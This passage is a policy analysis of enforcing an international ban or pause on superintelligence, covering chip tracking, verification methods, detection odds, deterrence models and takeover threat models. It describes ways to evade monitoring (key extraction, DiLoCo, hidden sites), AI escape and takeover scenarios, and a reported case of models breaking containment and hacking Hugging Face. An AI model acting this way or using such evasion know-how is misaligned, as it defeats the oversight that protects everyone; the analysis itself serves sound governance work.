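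This supports a ban, but it doesn't protect one from an evader with sixteen H100s. Those chips could supply the 10¹⁶ FLOP used for the study's small models in about two seconds. In a year they could supply 15 times the 2023 training compute at which Gundlach and colleagues calculated the full 3,360-fold saving. Their owner would get the full benefit of every method in the study, and would miss out only on future methods whose benefits appear in far larger runs.

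The study covers methods only up to 2023, leaves out post-training, and does not test better data experimentally. Epoch AI objects that the study projects results from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and attributes this mainly to better data.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and agrees that capabilities would eventually stagnate if compute stopped growing. But it suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because they expected more compute every year. People limited to small clusters would have good reason to look for methods that work on them. A ban could therefore slow research overall while shifting more of the remaining work towards methods that need little compute, the discoveries that would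 weaken the ban most.

### Restricting research

The MIRI draft would prohibit research that lowers compute needs and allow officials to tighten the limits. The head of its technical body could lower a training threshold or the 16-chip limit immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Inspectors supervising training runs would also learn whether methods were improving despite the ban.

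Scher and colleagues give two reasons for restricting research besides the steady yearly fall in compute needs. Progress sometimes comes in jumps, and somebody might find a very different approach that needs far less compute, which limits on chips would do little to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares share this worry. On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site, they suggest a research ban as well as a limit of about eight H100s, because people could study existing models, learn something about how intelligence works, and use it to invent more efficient methods.

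Inspectors would have to watch people as well as chips, because no register of clusters could reveal experiments as small as those that Gundlach and colleagues ran. The draft therefore provides for interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside organisations whose projects resemble prohibited ones. This is easier if only a few people need watching. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences, and tens of millions may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as they did with Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

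One argument against restricting research is that it is hard to decide what to prohibit. A ban is supposed to give researchers time to learn how to make AI safe, and much of that work involves studying how models function. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that such study can lead to more efficient methods, officials would have to restrict some of the research the ban was meant to make time for. Secrecy would also make it harder for outside scientists to judge how dangerous a system was. In the United States, the courts might strike the rules down. If only one country imposed them, others could take its secrecy as a sign that the research was worth pursuing.

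A research ban could be useful without stopping everyone. If it cut g from 3 to 2, sixteen chips would take 11 years instead of 7 to match the largest runs of 2025. The ban would greatly restrict scientific freedom, and whether four extra years justify that depends on how likely superintelligence is to be disastrous.

### Publishing research

Under Plan A, governments would make nearly all AI research public and rely on limits on compute. Anyone could read a developer's training code or repeat its experiments, but the weights and customers' data would stay protected. The participating governments would review developers' work, discuss anything that worried them, and ban it if they agreed.

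The newsletter Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues for this openness. When METR recently assessed the risk that AI companies could lose control of their models, it had to choose its questions in advance and justify each one, then wait months while companies decided which answers it could publish. With open research, outside scientists could look for dangers that nobody had thought to ask about. Competitors' staff, who know the work best, could report a company that broke the spirit of a rule. A company would also find it harder to build secret loyalties into a system that governments or armies depended on.

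Open research could also slow progress at the frontier, because a company that cannot keep a discovery to itself has less reason to spend money looking for one. But covert projects could read everything. The AI Futures Project concedes that if somebody discovered a much better approach, it would go straight to any covert project and nobody could undo that. Forethought warns of another drawback, the backlog of unused methods. Planned Obsolescence adds two political obstacles: companies would lose enormously valuable intellectual property, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

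Plan A relies on the covert project's shortage of chips to make up for this. In the branch of the plan described earlier, lawful developers have 200 times as much research compute as the covert project. If both sides spent the same share of that compute on their largest training run, the covert project could match a lawful model only after training methods had become 200 times as efficient. That would take nearly five years if efficiency grew 3× a year, but 2.3 years at 10× and 1.3 years at 60×, so Plan A also depends on slow algorithmic progress.

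Under a complete ban, publishing better methods would help evaders without giving anyone else a stronger model. Openness makes more sense in a joint slowdown, where governments have to judge work that is still going on. The case for restricting research also depends on how long the ban must last. If compute needs fall threefold a year, a pause of three or four years might work without such restrictions. If they fall 16-fold a year, someone with sixteen chips could match the largest runs of 2025 before the pause ended. A ban intended to last for decades would need to slow research too, because even if compute needs fell only 1.5-fold a year, sixteen chips would be enough to match those runs after 19 years.

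## Finding and stopping an evader in time, and what that costs

An evader that waits until training takes less compute has to hide its chips throughout the wait, and then hide the training too. Enforcers need to find the project only once, if they find it early enough to stop it. This is the main reply to the second premise of the one-evader argument, that some attempt will escape notice for long enough.

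### The odds of staying hidden

Suppose enforcers have the same chance d of discovering a project in every month that it runs. Their chance of finding it within T months is then

1 − (1 − d)ᵀ.

| Monthly chance of detection | 12-month project | 36-month project | 60-month project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 30% | 45% |
| 5% | 46% | 84% | 95% |
| 10% | 72% | 98% | over 99% |

If enforcers have a 5 percent chance of finding a project each month, they catch 84 percent of three-year projects but only 46 percent of one-year projects. With a 1 percent chance, they miss most three-year projects too. An evader can finish sooner by using more chips, but a larger stock is easier to find. Better training methods also shorten the project, without making it easier to find.

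The earlier example with twenty actors assumed that an attempt had a 40 percent chance of staying hidden. An 18-month project has that chance if enforcers find 5 percent of the projects still hidden each month. To cut the chance to 10 percent, as in the example's case with better detection, they would have to find about 12 percent each month.

The formula assumes that a project is equally likely to be found in any month, which probably overstates how many evaders enforcers would catch. Evaders take their biggest risks when they buy chips, move them and recruit staff, and a project that survives its first year may just be well hidden. Suppose enforcers have a 10 percent chance each month of finding any given project in one half of the total, and almost no chance of finding any in the other half. The average is still 5 percent, but they would catch only 49 percent of three-year projects instead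 of 84 percent.

Governments must also discover a covert project early enough to stop it. The response window is the time between discovery and the moment it is too late to stop the project. If governments need six months to confirm a report, agree on a response and carry it out, they must discover a 12-month project in its first six months. With a 5 percent chance of discovery each month, this delay reduces their chance of finding it in time from 46 to 26 percent. For a three-year project, the same delay reduces the chance only from 84 to 79 percent.

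False alarms make fast action harder. An agency watching 500 innocent sites, each with a 1 percent chance of looking suspicious in any month, would get five false alarms a month on average. If it had a 5 percent monthly chance of detecting one real project, it could expect about a hundred false alarms before detecting it. If the agency acted on every alarm, it would soon lose support, but waiting for certainty would leave it too little time to respond.

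### Following the chips

Nobody knows the true monthly chance, because nobody has run such a system, but it would depend on what inspectors could check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, divides the job into confirming that declared computing follows the rules and confirming that there is no large undeclared computing. It covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so a small private cluster would be outside the system.

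In the simplest check, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that this could start immediately if governments granted access. A more technical method would have each chip answer signals from servers around the world. Because signals take time to travel, a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. The method fails if somebody extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, since another device could then answer in its place.

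Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onward and also search the world for secret data centres. They prefer tracking because few companies make the chips and a covert site may be hard to spot. They expect anyone cheating on an agreement to spread training across many sites, so inspectors might also have to monitor fairly small data centres.

The main gap in the count is chips that changed hands before it began. Under Plan A, the American and Chinese governments would trace these through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project expects this to account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. At the end of 2025, the missing 1.5 percent of the world's stock would have been equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips, enough for a serious covert project.

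Electricity use can reveal a large site. At the server power given earlier, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes, and nearly all of it turns into heat. Satellites can photograph the substations and cooling equipment that such a site needs. But a government could put its chips next to an aluminium smelter, which can use even more power, to make them harder to spot. Sixteen H100s draw only about 20 kilowatts, which would look normal for a small business. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to other checks.

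### Checking what declared chips do

An evader does not need to hide a data centre if they can hide what it is used for. The operator of a registered data centre could report using it to answer customers' questions while training a prohibited model there.

One safeguard is compute accounting, in which the operator records every job its chips run and inspectors rerun a random sample to check that the results match. If 1 percent of the recorded jobs are false and rerunning a false job always exposes it, 300 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The records must also account for nearly all of the chips' time, because 1 percent of a year's chip time in a data centre with 10,000 H100s is enough for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft.

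Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to check such records:

- Security features inside the chips could log what they do. This would give inspectors the clearest view, but a country would have to trust chips that its rival may have designed or made, and operators might have to replace older ones.
- Devices on the cables could copy the data passing between chips for later analysis. Engineers could fit some versions to existing hardware, but the strongest versions need redesigned equipment.
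- Power meters and other sensors could show whether the chips worked as hard as the records claim. Inspectors would still need to rerun some jobs on computers that both sides trusted.

Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted computers "a tall order" and suggest a cruder measure that needs no access to anyone's code. Operators could limit fast connections to small groups of chips, say 128 each, and allow only slow connections outside the group. Slow connections could still carry text answers, which take little data, but they would hinder training across groups. At 10 megabytes a second, a one-terabyte training update for a model with a trillion weights would take about 28 hours to send. Methods such as DiLoCo, which send updates less often, weaken this limit, so inspectors could not rely on it alone.

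Most of the technology is unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the chip features, cable devices and sensors until researchers make substantial progress on them. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one device for existing chips in under two years, but that most other methods would take years of research. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* (2026), Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, says the United States does not yet have technology that could confirm with confidence that China had stopped.

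Money is a smaller obstacle. In a summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that verification might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can make up for some of the missing technology. A ban that began soon would therefore rely heavily on inspectors, and both governments would have to let them in.

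### Informants, interviews and spies

A project with many chips also needs people to run it, and any of them might report it. If 200 people know about the project and each has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it in a given month, the chance that at least one does is 18 percent. With 20 people, it is 2 percent. AI systems that can do more of the engineering would help an evader, because fewer people would have to keep the secret.

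The calculation again assumes that people act independently, but a government can prevent this by choosing loyal staff, isolating them and threatening their families. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. Inspectors could also interview employees and look for inconsistencies, although trained people can lie convincingly. Better lie detectors might help, but governments might use them for other purposes.

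Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers without the other country's consent, so they are useful against states outside an agreement and members that keep inspectors away from a secret site. But their evidence is harder for others to verify. A government may refuse to explain how it learned of a project, and other governments may then refuse to act.

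*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares combined verification methods to slices of Swiss cheese, since one slice can cover the holes in another. If three independent methods each had a 2 percent monthly chance of finding a project, together they would have almost a 6 percent chance. But the same evasion can defeat several methods at once. If a government doesn't declare a building, the building will have no cameras, cable devices or power meters, and inspectors won't know to visit it. Only chip records, satellites, informants and spies could still reveal it.

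### Why better checks expose more secrets

A government that obeys an agreement can still have good reasons to refuse inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) begins with the talks in early 1963 on a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors had to be able to visit the site. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political rather than technical judgments about how much doubt a government could accept. Inspections were also opportunities to spy. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

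Daley expects the same conflict in AI and thinks it would be worse. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a threshold. A joint office compares records of chip use with inventories and asks for access when something looks wrong. Detailed records would give each side more assurance but could reveal strategically valuable information. If the records were vaguer to protect that information, domestic opponents of the agreement could use the remaining doubts to demand stricter checks.

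According to Daley, better AI tools would not simply solve this problem, because the analysis that finds a violation in a country's records can also reveal things the country had a legitimate reason to hide. Better detection could therefore make governments less willing to share their records. Some methods would reduce this conflict by proving a fact about a training run without revealing how the developer carried it out, but they are largely unfinished.

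In Daley's case, both countries continue developing AI and so have new methods to protect. A ban would leave fewer such secrets, because nobody could lawfully train frontier models. However, data centres would still run existing models for companies, armies and intelligence services. An inspector could learn the data centres' locations and capacity, and perhaps how to disable them.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to calling Plan A's verification "trustless", because both governments would still have to trust the first count of chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. He adds that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule but cannot give it a reason to keep obeying once the balance of power has changed.

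### How quickly a paused rival could catch up

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long monitoring can keep two rivals from cheating on a pause. In his main example, the leading country is six months ahead. Both countries stop improving their AI systems but keep adding chips. The follower could then restart in secret and try to overtake the leader before the leader noticed.

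In this model, the follower's AI improves through its own research, which depends on how much compute it has, and through ideas that spread from the leader, which close 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month. At the start of the pause, a secret project would need 12 months to catch up.

A catch-up project that starts later takes less time. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After two years, the follower would have 16 times as much compute and could do its own research four times as fast. It would still start the same distance behind, so a comparison of the two countries' best systems would not reveal the change. Catching up would speed up by less than a factor of four, because ideas would not spread any faster. The time needed falls to 8.61 months after a one-year wait and 5.74 months after two years.

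Gan then gives each outcome a value for each country. Joint restraint is worth 2.5, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. If the leader discovers the cheating in time, it resumes development and both countries end up in the race. With a chance q of timely discovery, cheating is worth

3.2 − 2.2q

on average. That equals the 2.5 from restraint when q is about 32 percent. Monitoring can therefore deter a cheat while missing most attempts, because a failed attempt costs the cheat so much. But deterrence is not prevention. If the follower cheated anyway, it would have a 68 percent chance of succeeding.

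The less time a country has to discover cheating, the more intensively it must monitor its rival to have a 32 percent chance of doing so. Gan assumes that the cost of monitoring to each country rises in proportion to the number of discoveries it would make each month if the rival were cheating. Neither country will accept a cost above 1.5, the difference in value between restraint and a race.

| Month of the pause when cheating starts | Time to catch up | Discoveries a month needed to deter it | Cost to each country |
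|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 1.80 |

At 18.9 months into the pause, catching up takes 6.89 months and the cost of monitoring reaches 1.5. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but the countries would no longer consider it worthwhile. If monitoring cost half as much, they could cooperate through month 31.8, when a new secret project could no longer catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended. If it cost twice as much, they would never agree to cooperate. If the leader needed two months to restart in response to cheating, cooperation would end at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

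There is even less time to find and stop an evader when rivals have similar resources. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind the leader, with as much compute and relying only on its own research, would catch up in 4.4 months. An agreement with such a rival could not begin at Gan's main monitoring cost, but it could at half that cost.

These dates are not forecasts. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and he also chose the cost of monitoring himself. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time come from an AI Futures Project scenario. The result also depends on treating the loss of the lead as a strategic defeat. In Gan's example, a leader that waited out the whole pause would fall behind for a while but still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. His monitoring cost includes money and staff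 but leaves out the exposure of secrets, which worries Daley.

The reason the deadline shrinks is more convincing than the estimate of its exact length. If computing capacity keeps growing during a pause, a secret project can close the same gap in less time. Stopping the growth of chip stocks would remove this cause, but better training methods could still shorten the deadline. A lasting agreement would therefore need faster detection each year.

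### Stopping a project after finding it

In Gan's model, the punishment for cheating is that the race resumes. A government that regards superintelligence as a threat to everyone may be unwilling to restart it. This problem appears in the model when Gan replaces his milder assumptions with the scenario's 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a race. For the first six months of the pause, the leader would then rather keep waiting than restart, so the follower has no reason to fear discovery. Governments in that position would need another way to stop an evader.

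Sanctions are the mildest option, but they are slow. The United Nations Security Council first imposed sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006, and Iran accepted detailed limits on it in July 2015. An AI project that needed another six or twelve months could finish long before sanctions persuaded its government to stop it. Sanctions would be more useful as a threat before anyone cheated, or against suppliers of chips and spare parts, though an evader that already had enough hardware would have less to lose.

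Sabotage could work faster. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a system of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain sole control of powerful AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with covert cyberattacks at first and, in the extreme, with strikes on its data centres. They modelled the idea on nuclear deterrence and thought it already described relations between the leading AI powers. Such deterrence needs no treaty, so rivals could use the same threat against a state that refused to join a ban.

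The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer program that damaged about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and continued. Sabotage of an AI project might likewise delay it by months rather than end it, since the staff could restart from saved copies of the weights. The attackers would also have to find the project first. A government hiding its data centre from inspectors would probably also disconnect it from the internet, making a cyberattack much harder.

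In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would accept force as a last resort, and that the members of a ban should make their willingness to use it very clear in advance so that nobody miscalculates. They consider limited military action justified if it saves humanity, even if the targeted state escalates. They cite the American strike on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

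That precedent has two weaknesses. First, Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas several of the states most able to run a large covert AI project do. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States would risk nuclear war. Second, destroying a known site can make the next one harder to find. Iran suspended cooperation with international nuclear inspectors within weeks of the strike.

Using force also makes false alarms much more harmful. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because they believed it had weapons of mass destruction, but they found no stockpiles. Mistakes would be easy to make about AI, because a data centre looks the same from outside whether its chips are running a lawful model or training a prohibited one. A country that expected others to attack on weak evidence would have a reason to stay out of the ban or to hide lawful data centres.

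### Watching people or watching chips

Critics conclude that somebody will get around a ban unless governments watch everyone, which would be oppressive and violate people's privacy.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered an extreme version of this problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagined that physics allowed anyone to make a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Ordinary policing could not prevent every attack, and a tiny fraction of the population would be enough to destroy civilisation. As a possible response, he described making everyone wear a device that continuously transmits video and sound, which computers screen for dangerous activity. Bostrom knew that a tyrant could abuse such a system, but argued that some inventions might make even this the lesser danger.

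A ban therefore needs more surveillance when the prohibited thing is easier to make. Bostrom's imaginary bomb needs only household materials, but a frontier model needs thousands of chips from a handful of manufacturers, so governments can start by monitoring factories, large buyers and data centres.

The blogger Scott Alexander defends Plan A this way in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compares its rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. He expects the industry would become one of the most heavily regulated in America, but most other people would notice little. In January 2026, the Trump administration had already ordered chipmakers to check the identities of certain customers and submit chips for independent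 testing.

Nobody would need a licence for a laptop under these rules. Plan A estimates that an evader would have to link 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, which not even the Chinese government could do secretly. If production of consumer devices were heading for about twice its current level, the plan would consider limiting sales or changing the chips so that they could not train AI. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at present growth rates. He concedes that Plan A's ban on training new open-weight models after 2030 would be a real loss of freedom, although enforcing it would not involve searching anybody's computer.

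The line between AI chips and other chips could be hard to maintain. When the United States restricted exports of powerful AI chips in 2022, Nvidia made the A800 and H800, which stayed just within the limits. The government tightened the limits a year later. Under a ban, manufacturers would have the same incentive to design chips that stayed just within the limit. Each time officials lowered it in response, they would restrict more buyers who had nothing to do with frontier AI, such as film studios and university laboratories.

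Other critics doubt that governments would limit their controls to chip stocks. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, by an adviser on the American export controls, argues that there is no known technical way to identify or block only the dangerous uses of chips while protecting the privacy and freedom of nearly everyone else. The adviser spent months looking for one, and still thinks some controls are justified. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* warns that governments extend such powers beyond their original purpose, as when police acquire facial recognition to find missing children and then use it for mass surveillance. A government that can switch off chips used for prohibited training could also switch off chips used by an opponent.

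Alexander's reply is strongest for the plan he is defending, which leaves research open, and weaker for the MIRI draft, which limits private owners to 16 chips and restricts research. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* opposes such limits but accepts that governments could restrict hardware without seriously overriding individual rights. It objects to the surveillance of engineers and researchers that governments would need to control software and publications.

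The claim that a ban must be either easy to evade or oppressive is therefore mostly wrong for the first few years, while a dangerous project still needs a large stock of chips. It becomes more accurate if compute needs fall so far that a few gaming cards are enough for such a project. Enforcers would then have to accept more evasion, restrict research or start monitoring people's homes.

Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the abuse of monitoring equipment by having several parties approve any enforcement action that uses it. This would stop one government from shutting down another's data centres on a pretext. But it would also let a government with something to hide, or an ally to protect, stall for a few months, which could be long enough for a short project to finish.

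## Whether one success would be decisive

A covert project that finishes before anyone stops it satisfies the first three premises of the one-evader argument. The fourth premise is that its success defeats the purpose of the ban. Whether that is true depends on what the project built, which could be a copy of today's best model, a somewhat better model, or superintelligence.

### What an evader might build

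A copy of today's best model would not defeat a ban on superintelligence. The main proposals leave existing models in use, so the evader would have copied something other people already have. The copy could still do harm, because its owner could remove the safety restrictions. But today's models have already caused serious incidents without a ban, and so far people have been able to stop them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of containment during an internal test and hacked into Hugging Face's systems, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

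The danger of a copied model depends on when the ban begins. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argued in July that publishing K3's weights posed few risks, because the model probably lacked the dangerous hacking abilities of the best closed models. The article expected Chinese developers to reach that level within about six months. If so, the models available to copy would be more dangerous if a ban began in 2027 than if it had begun in mid-2026.

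It is harder to say whether a somewhat better model would be decisive. If an evader got a year ahead of everyone who obeys the ban, its model might find security flaws that older models miss, or help to design weapons. The United States already has a smaller lead over China, about half a year by 80,000 Hours' estimate, and that lead has not let it dictate to China. Under a ban, the evader's lead could grow, because nobody else could lawfully catch up. But other governments could still put pressure on the evader, defend themselves with older models, or lift the ban and try to catch up.

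Other governments would have much less time if the better model could do AI research. It could then help to build its successor, which would be even better at research, and so on. AI researchers call a rapid sequence of such improvements an intelligence explosion, and the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it a takeoff. A somewhat better model would serve as a warning if takeoff lasted years, but if it lasted days, the evader could have superintelligence before other governments had agreed on what to do.

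The ban is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, so it would fail as a prohibition if one evader succeeded. People disagree about whether that would also be an irreversible catastrophe.

### If any superintelligence would be fatal

Yudkowsky and Soares think a single superintelligence would be decisive, whether a careful government or a reckless company built it. In their view, developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, and cannot reliably give these systems the goals they intend. A superintelligence with other goals would have reasons to take resources that people need and to stop anyone from switching it off. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* adds that humanity would have to get the step to superintelligence right on the first try, whereas scientists normally learn by trial and error.

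This argument holds only if a superintelligence would be able to win as well as hostile. A covert project's rivals would have far more computers, factories and soldiers. In the fictional scenario of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI escapes from its developer's control, gets money and human helpers over the internet, and eventually releases an engineered virus. It does not need its own army or factories at the start. If something like that is possible, the size of the project that built the AI hardly matters.

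Nobody can test in advance whether one success would be decisive. Someone could accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about goals and still doubt that an AI in one hidden data centre could defeat the rest of the world. Biological experiments take time, for example, and even a very intelligent system might need many of them. But someone who thinks there is even a 20 percent chance that Yudkowsky and Soares are right would see one success as an enormous risk.

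### If power depends on resources

The opposing view is that an AI project's capabilities depend on how its resources compare with everyone else's. A project needs chips to run experiments, train a system, and then run enough copies of it to matter. In leaked remarks to investors, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said a lack of chips was slowing China down. By his account, training a frontier model would take 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, and the company could deliver only 16,000. According to Transformer, OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek had in total.

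A chief executive whose company is behind has an obvious reason to blame his suppliers, and Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones with far less compute. But the Chinese developers had someone to follow, and anyone evading a ban to build superintelligence would not.

A small project that succeeded would also need to use its AI system to gain power. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of Plan A, one participant argued that a covert project with the smartest AI in the world would not necessarily be a catastrophe. If the system could build an invincible army of microscopic robots in a basement, nothing would stop it. But if it had to build ordinary robots, use them to build better robots, and then build drones and more chips, other countries could see the construction and bomb it.

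This defence depends on how much industry already exists. The same participant pointed out that under Plan A the world would be full of robots and data centres by the time a covert project succeeded. A smarter AI could then try to seize some of them instead of building its own. If there were little advanced industry to seize, it would have to do more of its building in the open.

### Plan A's covert project

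The AI Futures Project worked through one covert project in detail in a branch of Plan A. In that branch, the Chinese government signs the deal with the United States but hides about 500,000 of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents. A hidden stock of that size is plausible, since it is smaller than Epoch AI's central estimate of what smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025.

*Introducing Plan A* predicts that the shortage of chips would slow the project. The hidden researchers could run far fewer experiments, train much smaller models and use fewer copies of AI systems to help with the work than lawful developers, who would keep adding chips. The paper estimates that the project would need somewhat more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion with its hidden chips.

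One reader was baffled that a covert project would need more than ten years for roughly the last year of the work, especially if it could read everybody else's research. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* assumes that, without a deal, AI systems would have fully automated AI research in 2030, and superintelligence would have followed soon after. In reply, AI Futures Project again pointed to the shortage of compute. A company racing in 2030 would have had tens of millions of H100e or a large share of them, while the covert project would have half a million.

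The scenario's authors are very confident that no covert project exists by 2040. They expect lie detectors and methods of checking data centres without exposing secrets to have improved enough by then to rule one out. They are less sure without that technology, but still think someone would very likely have found a project of this size. Their confidence therefore depends partly on inventions that nobody has yet shown to work. One author still sees an overall risk of around 20 percent that a covert project overtakes the deal or forces the governments to abandon it. Another gives the deal about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously weakening in its first ten years.

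### The dry tinder objection

Forethought accepts that a covert project would be short of chips, but worries more about the chips everyone else would have. It compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with wooden buildings for studying the fire. The wood is "dry tinder" that does no harm while the fire stays outside, but makes the fire spread much faster if it gets in.

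Under Plan A, governments hold back new methods from about 2030, but companies keep building data centres. The world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. According to Forethought, the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be about 25 times (5 × 5) faster than in 2030 if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040.

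The same rule explains why the covert project is slow. The table shows how long an intelligence explosion would take with less or more compute, assuming it would take a year with the compute of 2030. The covert project would have roughly a hundredth of the compute of a rival with 50 million H100e. The top row uses the estimate above, and the other two rows use lower values invented for comparison.

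| Speed-up from ten times the compute | With 1/100 of the compute | With 100 times the compute (2033) | With 10,000 times the compute (2040) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 25 years | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 2× | 4 years | 3 months | 23 days |
| 1.5× | 2 years and 3 months | 5 months | 10 weeks |

If compute matters a great deal, a hidden project with few chips is no great threat, but a government that openly breaks the deal and uses all its data centres is a very serious one. If compute matters less, that government would make slower progress, but the hidden project would be more dangerous. Supporters of Plan A cannot assume that compute matters a lot when they discuss covert projects and only a little when they discuss a breakdown of the deal.

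The figures in the top row are rough. The 14-hour figure is the hardest to believe, because it depends on the rule holding over a 10,000-fold increase and on no step in the research having a minimum length. The 25-year figure leaves out any methods the covert project could copy, and it would also be lower if the project had more chips. With 2.8 million H100e, the top of the AI Futures Project's range for what China could divert, the project would work more than three times as fast as with 500,000.

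The backlog of published but forbidden methods would add to the danger. The number of possible defectors would also grow during the 2030s, as more companies and countries acquired enough chips and knowledge to start a very fast intelligence explosion.

Forethought concludes from this that the pause would be unstable, because a government that feared a secret intelligence explosion elsewhere would be tempted to start its own before it was too late. It also concludes that if the deal collapsed, the race that followed would be faster and more dangerous than if nobody had paused.

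How much this matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. Someone who thinks an ordinary intelligence explosion has a 99 percent chance of killing everyone has little reason to fear that a faster one would be worse. But Plan A could create a new danger in the view of someone who expects a shortage of compute to prevent an intelligence explosion and puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent.

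### Whether rivals would destroy the data centres

Plan A would deter violations with a threat it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China would put its own in Canada. Chips in both places would stop working without regular coded messages from the other country. If either government broke the deal, the other could stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres. Both countries would then have roughly the computing power they had before the deal, which they would have kept in reserve.

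For this to work against a takeoff lasting days, the response would have to be faster than any past response to an arms-control violation. Forethought thinks a delay of a few days could be fatal. A defector might use millions of AI systems to look for flaws in the monitoring equipment, secretly disable the shutdown mechanism, or fly in troops to protect the data centres. It could also copy its new weights and methods elsewhere before the data centres were bombed, and begin the next race with a lead. A third strong country would complicate the arrangement further. If Europe built some of its data centres within reach of China and the rest within reach of the United States, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy some of them.

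Forethought is most concerned that governments would not carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks can expect a similar attack in return. With data centres, the same expectation would discourage the response that Plan A needs. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own as well. Its economic losses would be certain and immediate, and it might still lose the race.

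In Plan A's scenario, China would fall further behind the United States if both sides lost their exposed data centres. Before the attacks, in 2040, China would have 20 percent of the world's compute and the United States 35 percent. Afterwards, China would have 8 percent of what was left and the United States 80 percent. Destroying data centres might not be enough either, because a country with intact chip factories and many robots could soon rebuild them. The threat therefore has to cover much of the economy.

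The threat of strikes would be credible only if both governments stayed convinced that a fast intelligence explosion would probably end in disaster for everyone, including the country that started it. Leaders change, and a government that hesitated for even three days might act too late. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could order the strikes without human approval. That would shorten the delay, but a false alarm could then trigger strikes that destroyed much of the world economy before anyone had checked it.

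### Limiting chips instead of methods

Forethought leans towards starting with the reverse of Plan A's approach. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, and developers would improve AI slowly through better methods. A defector would have fewer chips to use, so an intelligence explosion would take longer and governments would have more time to respond. Plan A agrees that this version would probably be easier to enforce. One contributor to Plan A's publication expects that strict limits on compute supply alone could in many cases gain 15 to 30 years.

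However, Plan A allows more chips because with plenty of compute, developers can get capable AI from large models that reason in readable text, so people can check what the model is doing. With less compute, developers would have more reason to use models that reason in strings of numbers no human can follow. Better methods would also leak to covert projects. Forethought would try to limit this by improving security and favouring methods that work only on very large clusters or on the particular chips that lawful developers use.

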